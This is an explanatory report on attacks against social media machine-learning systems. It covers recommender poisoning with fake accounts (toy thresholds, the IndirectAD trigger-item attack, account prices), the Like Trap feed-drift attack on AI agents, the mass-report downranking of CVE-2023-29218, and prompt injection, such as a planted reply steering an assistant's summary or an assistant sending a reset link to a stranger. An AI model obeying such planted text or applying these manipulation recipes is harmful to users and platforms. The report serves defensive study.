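# Security of the machine-learning systems that run social media platforms

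## Where platforms use machine learning and how it can be attacked

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X receive far more material than their staff could read, so they leave most of the handling to machine-learning models, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Some of these models choose and order the posts each person sees. Others look for posts that break the platform's rules, estimate users' ages, or answer requests for help. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues noted in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2022) that more than half the world's population used social media, and compared the models that choose posts to a personal newspaper editor for each user.

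Many people have a reason to mislead these models. Spammers want readers, sellers of banned goods want their advertisements to stay up, twelve-year-olds want to pass for eighteen, and thieves want other people's accounts. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), report AI 100-2 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. It treats break-ins to the computers that run a model as ordinary cybersecurity.

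### From upload to feed

When someone uploads a photo with a caption to Instagram, the post first goes through a moderation classifier, a model that labels a post as allowed or prohibited, or scores how likely it is to break a rule. At Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, one model estimates whether the post is, for example, hate speech. Separate software uses that estimate to determine whether to act, which can mean deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, or sending it to a human reviewer (Meta, 2022).

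*What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common for online platforms to have software screen everything and people review what the software cannot confidently resolve. The volume of content makes this hard to avoid. Facebook and Instagram receive billions of items a day, according to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), and Meta has a little over 15,000 reviewers. Even at one billion items a day, each reviewer would have to check more than 65,000. Models therefore also order the reviewers' queue, and Meta says it puts the potentially most harmful posts first.

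People will probably make a smaller share of decisions in the future. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer models have consistently outperformed the existing systems in the company's own tests. People will still write policy, train and check models, and make high-impact decisions, such as final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

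A moderation classifier can produce a false positive, by labeling a harmless item as prohibited, or a false negative, by labeling a prohibited item as harmless. Meta illustrates both errors with three nearly identical images. The first carries a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first with a computer's menu bar across the top. The third differs from the first by two small words that make the headline true. Software that matches images too loosely removes the accurate third image (a false positive), while software that matches them too strictly lets the screenshot through (a false negative). An attacker may want a false negative to sell drugs, or a false positive to silence a rival.

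A post that stays up reaches a user's feed only if the ranking system (also called a recommender system) selects it. The system usually works in two steps, because scoring every post for every user with a large model would take too much computation. X (2026) describes these steps in the notes to its published ranking code. The first retrieves relevant candidates from millions of items, and the second orders a much smaller set by predicted engagement. In a later version of the notes, X explains that the candidates include posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a model finds elsewhere.

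The platform ranks candidates by a score. For each candidate, the model predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The score is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …, where each p is the probability of one action and each w is the importance the company attaches to that action. A copy of X's notes on HackerNoon calls this a weighted combination of predicted engagements. A platform can also count some actions, such as blocks, mutes, unfollows and reports, against a post or its author. Actions that lower a ranking in this way are called negative signals.

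### Age estimation and the support assistant

Most users never knowingly deal with the moderation classifier or the ranking system. Two other models meet them face to face.

An age-estimation model, trained on faces of people whose ages the developer knew, typically takes a selfie or a short video and returns an estimated age. Ordinary software then compares the estimate with the legal or company age limit and opens the account, closes it, or asks for further proof. The estimate always has some margin of error, so the platform must decide how far above the limit an estimate has to be before accepting it.

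The support assistant is a large language model, a model that produces text in reply to text. ChatAI's *Meta Expands AI Content Moderation, Cuts Reliance on Human Reviewers*, a secondary account, reports that Meta is rolling one out worldwide on Facebook and Instagram to give help around the clock. An assistant that can only explain the help pages carries limited risk, but some assistants can also take actions. In these systems, software passes the user's message to the model, runs a function if the model's reply names one (for example, "send a password-reset link"), and returns the result to the model for its next reply. The damage an attacker can do by misleading the assistant depends mainly on which functions the platform has attached to it and whether each has an authorisation check, a fixed test in ordinary software that decides whether the requester may perform the action.

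### Learning from strangers

A company trains a moderation classifier on old posts, each labelled as breaking a rule or not. The model has many adjustable values, called parameters. Training software runs the posts through the model, measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the gap, repeating this many times. Once the model is in service, it uses the same parameters to score posts that nobody has labelled.

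A trained model relies on whatever features separated its training examples, which may not be the features a person would use. Researchers have argued for years about why tiny changes to an input can flip the result. *Adversarial Machine Learning on Social Network* (2021), a survey, lists several rival explanations. One is that many tiny changes add up. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Shifting every input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). A photo can have millions of pixel values, so the total increase may be large even though no single pixel has visibly changed. Another explanation is that models use patterns that predict the label in the training data but mean nothing to a human eye. If so, models are vulnerable partly because they have learned to predict the labels well.

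Strangers supply nearly every input to a social media platform's models, including posts, selfies and messages to the assistant. They also supply much of the training data. A ranking system learns from clicks, likes, comments and shares, and from what people scroll past. Moderation classifiers learn from reviewers' verdicts on posts that strangers wrote. Many industrial models, by contrast, never face an adversary. When a factory trains a model to spot cracked bottles, nobody designs the bottles to fool the model, and the factory takes the pictures with its own camera and has its own staff label them.

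The ranking system is the more exposed of the two. A reviewer decides whether a post is labelled as prohibited, but a like serves as a label without anyone checking whether the user's interest was sincere. Knott and colleagues point out that a ranking system influences its own later learning, because people can only respond to the items it shows them, and they respond more to those near the top. They worried that this loop would lead users towards ever narrower content. It could also help a manipulator, since a post that fake likes have pushed up will collect real likes from people who would not otherwise have seen it.

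### Evasion, poisoning and prompt injection

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model misclassifies it, while people still understand it as intended. An everyday example is a spam email that gets past the filter by misspelling the name of a pill that readers still recognize. Spam filters were among the early targets, and Vassilev and colleagues trace demonstrations against them to 2004.

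Attackers in the field often evade detection with simpler methods than the elaborate optimisation that academic work tends to study. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages (fake log-in pages that steal passwords), which passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. The researchers found 100 adversarial cases among 4,600 of these, and the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. Attackers have also tried simple methods against face checks. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US states used for unemployment claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification, some with masks and some with pictures of other people. ID.me was verifying identity rather than age, but both kinds of check rely on a camera image of a face.

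A poisoning attack changes a model's later outputs by feeding it false data to learn from. A restaurant owner who buys five-star reviews poisons a recommendation service if it learns from them and starts suggesting the restaurant to people who like good food. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. In 2016, users of Twitter (now X) took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations.

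Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. That is true of a model that a company trains once on data it has collected and checked, but much less true of a ranking system, because anyone with an account can contribute training data by liking a post. The documented cases in the NIST report fit this pattern, since all the attacked systems were continually updated on data from outsiders.

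Continuous updating also makes it harder to separate poisoning, which the taxonomy places in the training stage, from evasion, which it places in the deployment stage. A fake like can affect ranking immediately, because the ranking system uses the account's engagement history as an input, and again later, when the like becomes a training example. An experimenter who sees a post rise after a burst of fake likes cannot tell from that alone whether the model has learned anything.

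Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the replies under a post, one of which tells the assistant to recommend a certain shop. The summary may then recommend the shop. This can work because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the replies all reach the model as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably marks which parts are instructions. Vassilev and colleagues compare the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

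A prompt injection is direct when the attacker is the person talking to the assistant. It is indirect when a third party plants the text somewhere the model will read it, and the victim is then often a user who asked an innocent question. If an assistant hands over an account because a stranger simply asked for it, and no operator instruction forbade this, the request was not an injection because it did not override any instruction.

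### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks first by aim. Most attacks on platforms are integrity violations, in which the attacker gets the model to produce a desired result, such as leaving a banned post up or accepting a child as an adult. An availability attack makes the system useless for everybody. In one early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, and the filter then blocked too much real mail to be practical. A privacy attack extracts information, such as the data behind a model or a customer's details. Models that generate text are also open to misuse, in which someone gets around the operator's limits on what the model may produce.

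Attacks on a model differ in how much the attacker knows about it. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Researchers study this case mostly to find the worst an attacker could do. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see the model's outputs but not its code or parameters. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows something in between. Attacks on X are somewhat grey-box because X has published its ranking code, so attackers can read how the system fits together even if they do not have the parameters used in production.

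The typical attacker resembles the one Yang and colleagues describe, who has an ordinary account, posts content to see whether it gets through, and sometimes also sees the model's confidence score. Each post serves as a query to the model, and recent attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also build a substitute model, use full knowledge of it to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the platform's model, where it often works too. Platforms do have some advantages over laboratory targets. They can suspend an account that keeps probing, and an attacker learns less from a quiet demotion than from a deletion.

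The NIST report also lists what an attacker might control. On a social media platform the list works out roughly as follows.

| What the attacker controls | What it means on a platform | Does an ordinary account give it? |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Posting and watching the outcome, or asking the assistant | Yes |
| Inputs to a finished model | One's own post, photo or selfie | Yes |
| Outside material that a language model reads | A reply or profile text that an assistant later summarises | Yes, if the assistant reads such text |
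| Training data | Likes, follows, reports and posts | A little, and more with many accounts |
| Labels on training data | Whether an example counts as liked or as prohibited | Yes for likes; reviewers set most moderation labels |
| Parameters of the model | Changing the model directly | No |
| Source code | Changing the training or ranking software | No |

An outsider with neither of the last two can still do a lot, and the main constraint is often the number of accounts needed.

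### Model weakness, software bug or abused design

News reports tend to call all of this "hacking the algorithm". But a harmless post can disappear from people's feeds in very different ways.

A moderation classifier may misjudge a post, perhaps because an opponent of the author has worked out which innocent phrases it scores badly and provoked the author into using them. This is a weakness of the model, because the software around it uses the score as its programmers intended.

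Alternatively, the classifier may have scored the post correctly, but the software read the score from the wrong field or counted one person's report a hundred times. These are ordinary software bugs that could happen even if a person had produced the score.

People can abuse a platform's reporting system without causing a model error or exploiting a bug in the code. For example, a hundred real people may agree to report the same post, and the platform will count a hundred reports, as designed.

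These problems need different remedies. A good fix removes a bug permanently. More and better training examples can reduce a model weakness, but Vassilev and colleagues stress that the widely used algorithms have no proof of security. They also stress that stronger attacks later broke many published defences, and that making a model more robust usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on honest inputs. To counter abuse of the design, the platform has to change the rule being abused. If it gives reports less weight, for example, reports of real threats also count for less.

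Some failures involve both a weakness in the model and a fault in ordinary engineering. For example, an assistant might send a password-reset link to a stranger's address because the stranger asked convincingly. The model's weakness is that it can be manipulated this way, but the software also let the model's output give access to an account without an authorisation check. The company could have avoided that second fault with any model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend building systems on the assumption that a model can and will produce malicious output when malicious people use it. By that standard, the missing check is the more serious failure.

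Poisoning is harder to distinguish from abuse of the design. A ranking system has been poisoned if it learns from ten thousand likes sent by accounts that one person controls, because those likes are false data. When real fans coordinate the same number of likes in a group chat, they are abusing the design instead, since the likes accurately record what the fans did. Both can have the same effect on everybody else's feed and look identical from the outside, and telling them apart usually takes account records that only the platform holds.

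## How fake accounts change what a ranking system recommends

Many ranking systems use collaborative filtering, a method that predicts what one person will like from what other people have liked, without needing information about what each item is about. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as a table with one row per user and one column per item. A cell holds a star rating or a record that the user clicked or liked the item.

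A ranking system can use the table in two basic ways. A user-based system finds people whose rows resemble yours and suggests what they liked. An item-based system compares columns, so if many people who liked one video also liked another, it shows the second video to people who have liked only the first. Anyone who opens an account adds a row to the table, and that row influences what strangers see. Researchers have studied shilling, the planting of false rows, since at least 2004.

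### Ten accounts in a toy example

A common measure of how close two items are is the cosine similarity of their columns. When the table records only likes, the formula is

similarity(A, B) = (people who liked both) / √(likers of A × likers of B).

The result runs from 0, when nobody liked both items, to 1, when exactly the same people liked each. Dividing by the size of the two audiences keeps a very popular item from looking similar to everything.

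Suppose 400 people like a popular video about baking bread, 400 like a video about sourdough, and 60 like both. The similarity is 60/√(400 × 400) = 0.15. An attacker uploads an advertisement for diet pills, which nobody likes, and has n fake accounts like both the advertisement and the bread video. The bread video now has 400 + n likers, the advertisement has n, and all n are shared. The two similarities to the bread video are

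- advertisement: n/√((400 + n) × n)
- sourdough video: 60/√((400 + n) × 400)

The factor √(400 + n) appears in both scores and cancels, so the advertisement is the closer neighbour when √n > 60/20 = 3, or n > 9. With ten fake accounts, the advertisement scores 0.156 and the sourdough video scores 0.148, so the system starts recommending the diet-pill advertisement to people who like bread.

The attack needs few accounts because no real users have liked the advertisement. Every account that likes it also likes the bread video, so the overlap is 100% of the advertisement's likes. If 100 real people had already liked the advertisement and none of them had liked the bread video, the attacker would need 35 accounts.

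The attacker needs more than s²/b fake accounts, where s is the number of people the genuine neighbour shares with the popular item and b is the neighbour's total number of likers. If all the audiences were a thousand times larger, the attacker would need just over 9,000 accounts. Because the threshold doesn't depend on the platform's total number of users, an attacker can attach an item to a niche topic with few fake accounts even on an enormous platform.

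One defence is to give less weight to similarities based on few people. The platform could multiply each similarity by s/(s + 50), where s is the number of shared likers. The sourdough video would keep 60/110 of its similarity, while an advertisement with ten fake likers would keep only 10/60. The attacker would then need 25 accounts instead of ten.

Replacing the 50 with a larger number has a limited effect, because the attacker in this example never needs more than 32 accounts, however large the number. The correction also penalizes honest new videos. A new video with five real likers, all of them fans of the bread video, keeps only one eleventh of its similarity.

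### Retweets as votes

In 2021, Andy Patel, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tried this kind of attack on data he had collected from Twitter. F-Secure's *New research shows how the AI in online recommendations can be manipulated* describes the experiment. Patel trained simple models to recommend accounts, using the number of times one user retweeted another as a measure of preference. After he added retweets between selected accounts and retrained the models, a chosen account began to appear in the recommendations for a small control group, even when he had added very few retweets.

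F-Secure called the results illustrative, because nobody outside Twitter could tell how closely Patel's models resembled the real ones. Twitter had since suspended many of the accounts in his data, including some he had focused on. That fits Patel's suspicion that organised groups were already doing something similar, although Twitter may have suspended the accounts for other reasons. In Help Net Security's *Secure AI is the foundation of trustworthy AI*, he said platforms have trouble confirming such attacks because they see the result but not how it came about.

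Some evidence also comes from live sites. Mao and colleagues cite a 2013 attack in which Xing, Meng and others got fake clicks into the personalised services of YouTube, Google and Amazon, and a 2017 attack by Yang, Gong and Cai on sites including YouTube, Amazon, eBay and Yelp. These results show that the attack can work outside a laboratory, but those systems have changed a good deal since, so the results are weak evidence of how difficult it would be today.

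### IndirectAD and the trigger item

Many recommenders use methods such as matrix factorisation instead of comparing columns directly. Matrix factorisation gives each user and each item a short list of numbers. It predicts a user's interest in an item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions match the likes and ratings in the table. Items that the same people like tend to get similar lists, so planted overlap can work here too, though nobody can calculate the threshold by hand.

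Researchers usually measure the effort needed to attack such a model by the poisoning ratio, the number of accounts the attacker controls divided by the number of users in the data. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier attacks typically needed a ratio above 1%. On a platform with a million users, that means more than 10,000 accounts, and many people concluded that the threat was mostly theoretical.

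IndirectAD is an attempt to lower the ratio. The attacker does not know which model the platform uses but has some of the platform's data, such as the product reviews that Amazon has released for research. The attacker trains a substitute model on that data and uses it to test which existing item would be easiest to push towards the intended audience. That item becomes the trigger, like the bread video in the toy example. The fake accounts then interact with the trigger, the item the attacker actually wants to promote, and other items that make the profiles look ordinary. Finally, the attacker repeatedly tests the fake profiles on the substitute model and adjusts them so that they promote both the trigger and the intended item.

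Mao and colleagues measured success with the hit ratio, the share of real users who find the promoted item among their top 20 recommendations. They used four public datasets: book and art-supply reviews from Amazon, activity on the games shop Steam, and the film ratings of MovieLens 1M. The targets were WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, and two neural networks called ItemAE and Mult-VAE. For comparison they ran an earlier fake-profile attack by Tang, Wen and Wang (2020). These are the hit ratios for WRMF:

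| Dataset and poisoning ratio | Fake accounts | No attack | Earlier attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Books, 0.1% | 10 | 0% | 0% | 1.1429% |
| Amazon Books, 0.05% | 5 | 0% | 0% | 0.3810% |
| Amazon Arts, 0.1% | 9 | 0.0110% | 0.0127% | 0.7340% |
| Amazon Arts, 0.05% | 4 | 0.0127% | 0.0127% | 0.0285% |
| Steam, 0.1% | 15 | 0% | 0.1181% | 0.8264% |
| Steam, 0.05% | 7 | 0% | 0% | 0.8264% |
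| MovieLens 1M, 0.1% | 3 | 5.3571% | 5.5672% | 6.5126% |
| MovieLens 1M, 0.05% | 1 | 5.8224% | 5.3571% | 6.1975% |

The attack also worked on models the attacker had not trained against. On Amazon Books at a ratio of 0.1%, the promoted item reached 0.7619% of top-20 lists with either neural network. This makes sense because all three models learn from the same table, which the attack changes.

These effects are small, and some may be noise. All the Amazon Books hit ratios are whole multiples of 0.0952%, or one in 1,050, which suggests the researchers checked roughly 1,050 recommendation lists. If so, the main result amounts to about 12 lists when the attack used ten fake accounts and four lists when it used five. On MovieLens, one fake account raised the hit ratio by less than the difference between the two runs without an attack.

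The Amazon Books figures in the table also come from a case that favoured the attacker, who targeted a cluster of users with similar tastes. With randomly chosen users, the WRMF figures fell to 0.4019% and 0.0117%.

The earlier attack does not always score zero. Mao and colleagues later tested how easy the attacks were to detect, again on Amazon Books with WRMF and random users. In that test, the earlier attack scored 0.3059% at the 0.1% ratio, compared with 0.7375% for IndirectAD. At the 0.05% ratio, it scored 0.1530% and IndirectAD scored 0.1857%, a difference smaller than the reported variation between runs. The evidence that a trigger item helps is therefore fairly good at 0.1% and much weaker at 0.05%.

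A social media platform would also be harder to attack than any of these datasets. The fake accounts would have to get past registration checks and fraud detection, neither of which Mao and colleagues tested. An attacker who only had data from an unrelated site would probably do worse, because the substitute model would resemble the real one less. And on a platform with a two-step ranking system, an item that collaborative filtering retrieves still has to rank highly in the second step, where a different model predicts engagement.

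### What the accounts cost

Decent public figures for the price of opening a fake account have been available since late 2025. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and vendors with thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers will receive that code for anyone who pays. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what these vendors charge, and the research behind it appeared in *Science* as *Mapping the online manipulation economy*.

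The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $0.08 for Meta, $0.10 for X or Instagram and $0.11 for TikTok. At the price for X, the attacks discussed so far would cost:

| Attack | Accounts | Price at $0.10 each |
|---|---|---|
| Toy example, no defence | 10 | $1 |
| Toy example with the s/(s + 50) correction | 25 | $2.50 |
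| 0.05% of a platform with a million users | 500 | $50 |
| 1% of a platform with a million users | 10,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.05% of a platform with 500 million users | 250,000 | $25,000 |

The last row applies a ratio measured on datasets of about 6,000 to 32,000 users to 500 million users, and nobody has shown that it holds at that scale. Even so, a company or a government could easily afford to get past phone verification alone, and in the smaller cases a teenager probably could too.

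These prices cover only the code, so the true cost is higher. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If the buyer pays for failed attempts too, the 21% rate makes each working account almost five times as expensive. The attacker must also give the accounts a believable history and keep the platform from linking them to one another, and the index does not include those costs.

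Prices vary much more between countries than between the large platforms. Averaged over all the services in the index, a verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. An attacker on Facebook can mostly ignore the expensive countries, because most readers won't notice that an account posting about one country was registered in another. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, which reveal the country. In the month before national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no such link for Facebook or Instagram.

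Engagement is even cheaper if the buyer does not need to own the accounts. A NATO research centre that tested platforms with purchased engagement found that €10 buys 10,000 likes, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. That is a tenth of a cent per like, presumably because sellers use the same accounts for many customers. But 10,000 likes on one post make it look popular without linking it to anything else. The attack in the toy example requires the same accounts to like the bread video too, and IndirectAD requires the attacker to control most of what each account does.

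### When the reader is an AI agent

An attacker may not need fake likes at all if the victim's own likes can do the work. Xing, He and Li (2026), in *The Like Trap*, tested this on AI agents, language models that run a social media account on a person's behalf. They used a simplified version of OASIS, a program that simulates a social network. OASIS turns the user's profile and every post into lists of numbers and compares them by cosine similarity, this time of meaning instead of audience. A post's score is

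(similarity to the profile) × (1 + average similarity to the posts the user recently liked).

In the main experiments, the second factor covered the last five liked posts. The attacker writes posts in five stages and publishes them all at once. The first stage is very close to the user's profile, and each later stage is a little further away. When the agent likes posts from the first stage, the second factor rises for the next stage, which would otherwise have ranked too low to appear.

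The formula also limits how far the feed can drift. Suppose the last ordinary post to qualify for the feed has a similarity of 0.8 to the profile. Without any liked posts, a planted post needs a similarity above 0.8 to displace it. Now suppose the agent's last five likes are all nearly identical planted posts, each with a similarity of x to the profile. Another such post scores about 2x. The ordinary post resembles the liked ones only as far as both resemble the profile, so it scores about 0.8 × (1 + 0.8x). The planted post ranks higher once x exceeds 0.8/(2 − 0.8²), or about 0.59.

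Xing and colleagues ran the attack on 50 profiles for 400 rounds each, with 200 planted posts among 2,000 ordinary ones. They tested six language models, from GPT-5.4 to small open ones. In each round, the system randomly drew ten posts from the 100 with the highest scores and showed them to the agent. Depending on the model, posts from the last stage first filled half the feed after an average of 179 to 247 rounds. Between 48 and 68 planted posts reached the top 100 even though their similarity to the profile alone would have kept them out. A separate test with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people can use to run their accounts, gave similar results.

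The planted posts shifted the feed even when agents did not prefer them to ordinary posts. GPT-5.4 liked planted posts more often, but GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro liked both kinds about equally often. The agent's instructions made a large difference. Feeds drifted faster when Xing and colleagues told agents to prefer posts similar to earlier favourites. Agents told to look for variety liked far fewer planted posts, and their feeds drifted more slowly. An agent's owner could tell it to look for variety without any help from the platform.

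It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real platform. One post in eleven belonged to the attacker, a share no outsider could reach on Instagram or X. The simulation also left out other users, popularity and the age of posts, all of which would compete with the planted material. It removed each post the agent liked, so the best ordinary posts gradually ran out, which may explain some of the drift. Xing and colleagues measured control over the feed but did not show that an agent with a captured feed goes on to do anything harmful.

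The attack also differs from the one in IndirectAD, although both papers use the term "poisoning". The Like Trap doesn't involve retraining a model. The false data enters through one user's list of recent likes and drops out once that user has liked enough other posts.

### Catching coordinated accounts

Fake accounts are easiest to stop at registration. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual phone numbers, which partly explains why one vendor's verifications failed so often. Physical SIM cards from ordinary phone companies are much harder to tell apart from a real user's. The security company Trend Micro warned in *SMS PVA*, its report on these vendors, that blocking numbers with a history of abuse would not be enough either, because the vendors have so many numbers. Another security company, DomainTools, reported in August in *SecuritySnack* (2026) that openly fraudulent account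 sellers had continued to expand since its previous report in December 2024.

Once an account is open, the platform has to judge it by its behaviour. Coordination is sometimes easy to spot. F-Secure's *Live Coverage Of A Disinformation Operation Against The 2019 EU Parliamentary Elections* reports political tweets with more retweets than likes. Real readers rarely produce that pattern, but a seller of fake engagement can hide it by adding likes.

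Language models have made it easier to fake the rest of an account too. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI models write product reviews to go with fake ratings. They report that the resulting profiles were more effective and harder to detect than those of earlier attacks.

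Another approach is to search the recommender's data for accounts with odd combinations of likes. Mao and colleagues tried two such detectors on IndirectAD. They measured each by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

The first detector, a published method called Catch the Black Sheep, starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion to connected accounts and items. Its AUC was at most 0.22, meaning it consistently rated the fake accounts as less suspicious than real users. Reversing its scores would have produced a fairly good detector, but only for a defender who already knew how this attack behaves.

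The second detector scored each account by how often its items occur together across the whole dataset. It reached an AUC of 0.72 with ten fake accounts. This is of limited use when fake accounts are so rare, because an average fake account ranks as less suspicious than 28% of real users, which means thousands of people in the Amazon Books data. When only 30% of the fake accounts contained both the trigger and the promoted item, the AUC fell to 0.61, but the hit ratio also fell, from 0.74% to 0.40%, so avoiding even this weak detector makes the attack less effective.

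Detectors that look for sudden changes can miss gradual ones. F-Secure's *How AI is already being poisoned against you* (2020) points out that an attacker can use throwaway accounts to learn what triggers detection, then feed in false data slowly enough to avoid a visible jump. This takes time, which is a bigger problem for someone trying to influence an election a week away than for someone selling diet pills.

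A platform can also reduce the influence of accounts it does not yet trust, without deciding which are fake. If a like from a new account counted as a tenth of a like, the attacker in the toy example would need 91 accounts instead of ten. At the price for X, these would still cost only about $9, but the attacker would also have to get all 91 past the other checks or wait until they were no longer new. Real newcomers would lose nine tenths of their influence while their accounts were new.

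Some researchers instead try to make the model less sensitive to small differences, for example by deliberately altering its lists of numbers during training. Mao and colleagues did not test whether this stops IndirectAD.

Detection matters partly because repairing a poisoned model takes a lot of work. The company has to find the false interactions, go back to a version of the model from before the attack, and retrain it on all later data except the false interactions. F-Secure argued that large platforms are attacked too often to keep doing this and leave poisoned models in service, but it offered no measurements to support that claim. A ranking system that retrains often on recent data may also recover on its own, unless the recommendations it made in the meantime have already attracted likes from real users.

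## Manipulated rankings on Twitter and TikTok

Coordinated accounts can lower a rival's posts in the rankings as well as raise their own. On 31 March 2023, Twitter published much of the code that ranked its posts. The next day, an Argentine developer complained on the code-sharing site GitHub that the software "allows for coordinated hurting of account reputation without recourse", according to CyberScoop's *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds* (2023).

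### How blocks and reports could lower a post

Negative signals could hurt an account through its reputation score or through the model that ranked posts.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, describe the reputation score, called TweepCred, from a 2025 version of the same code. It relies on PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. Each account passes some of its own standing to the accounts it follows, so a follower with high standing is worth more than one with little. Software converts the result, r, into a score:

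score = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r),

rounded and kept between 0 and 100.

Unfollowing an account removes a link and lowers its r. Blocking it has the same effect if the blocker was a follower, because a block on Twitter also ends the follow. But because the score depends on the logarithm of r, an account that loses a tenth of its r drops by only about half a point, and it would have to lose 85% to drop by ten points. Fake accounts also add little to a target's r, so their unfollows remove little, and if they follow a target only to unfollow it later, they mostly reverse the increase they caused. Mass unfollowing therefore looks like a weak attack on a well-known account.

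Mutes and reports do not change who follows whom, so in this version of the code they could do more damage through the ranking model. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* explains that the 2023 model scored a post by adding up weighted probabilities of different actions. Some of the weights were public, and the newsletter article *X just open sourced its algorithm* gives +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with and roughly −369 for a report. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis in which such a reply counted as much as 150 likes. On those figures, the weight of one report cancelled that of about 738 likes.

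These weights apply to predictions, so a small change in a prediction can change a post's score a lot. Twitter kept retraining the model on users' interactions, so a report could also become a training example. Coordinated reports could then raise the model's estimate of the chance that an ordinary viewer would report the target's post. An increase from 0% to 0.1% would lower the post's score as much as a drop of 74 percentage points in the estimated chance of a like. Nobody outside Twitter could work out how many reports this would take, because the company had not published the trained model or its data.

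### A vulnerability or a design decision

MITRE, a US non-profit, assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws so that people can refer to them consistently. It numbered this one CVE-2023-29218 and would not tell CyberScoop who had submitted it. Flaws in social media software had received such numbers before, including two involving Mastodon.

Many accounts could lower a target's reputation score by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting it. The National Vulnerability Database, maintained by NIST, classes this attack as a denial of service, and according to its entry attackers used it in March and April 2023. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the entry in *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), which lists NIST's severity score as 7.5 out of 10, rated high.

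NIST's analysts calculated this score with a standard formula. They judged that the attack worked over the internet, was not complex, and needed no prior privileges or action by the victim. They rated its effect on availability as high and found no effect on the secrecy or integrity of data. GCVE's *CVE-2023-29218* lists the score's two parts, 3.9 for ease of attack and 3.6 for impact.

The score looks too high. A high effect on availability normally means an attacker can shut people out of a system or a critical part of it. Here the target could still log in and post, but to a smaller audience. The attacker also needed Twitter accounts, which arguably counts as a low level of privilege. Changing those two entries lowers the score to 4.3, which is medium.

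On 2 June 2023, MITRE marked the entry as disputed and added Twitter's reply. The company argued that letting people unfollow, mute, block and report, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision, rather than a security vulnerability".

Twitter had a reason to use blocks in its rankings. If a thousand strangers independently block a spammer, everyone else is probably better off seeing less of the spammer. The abuse was not an ordinary bug, because no patch could stop it while leaving every block with its full effect. But a deliberate design can still be insecure, and Twitter's reply did not address the developer's objections that groups could coordinate and that their targets had no recourse. Twitter could have kept the signals but given less weight to blocks from accounts that acted together, or it could have told authors that their reach had fallen and let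 them appeal.

One Twitter user, "el gato malo", suggested counting mutes, blocks and reports only from accounts with a blue check mark, which people could buy with a subscription. Attacks would then cost much more than they do with accounts verified for ten cents each, but Twitter would ignore most people who report harassment. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, responded by offering a million-dollar bounty for whoever was behind the botnets, "if convicted".

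There is little public evidence that the attack worked. The same user claimed that botnets and activists were "crushing accounts" this way, but CyberScoop reported no measured loss of reach. If attackers were active in March, keeping the code secret had not stopped them, because Twitter published it only on the last day of the month.

### What X published in 2026

By September 2025, when X updated the old code, the reputation score affected the main feed only as one input to the ranking model, according to Bekavac and Mayer. Reports still had their own weight, which X could set from −20,000 to 0. The code did not show which value X used.

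X then replaced the ranking system. Social Media Today reported that Musk said ranking had been "purely AI" since November. On 20 January 2026, X published new code built around a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI.

The transformer reads the candidate posts and a list of the user's recent actions, such as likes, replies and shares. It estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on each post. PPC Land (2026) lists all 15, of which four are negative: marking a post as "not interested", blocking the author, muting the author and reporting the post. Unfollowing is not among them. The model cannot compare candidates with one another, so a post's score does not depend on the other posts in the batch. Software combines the probabilities into a weighted score, as in 2023,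 and then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author.

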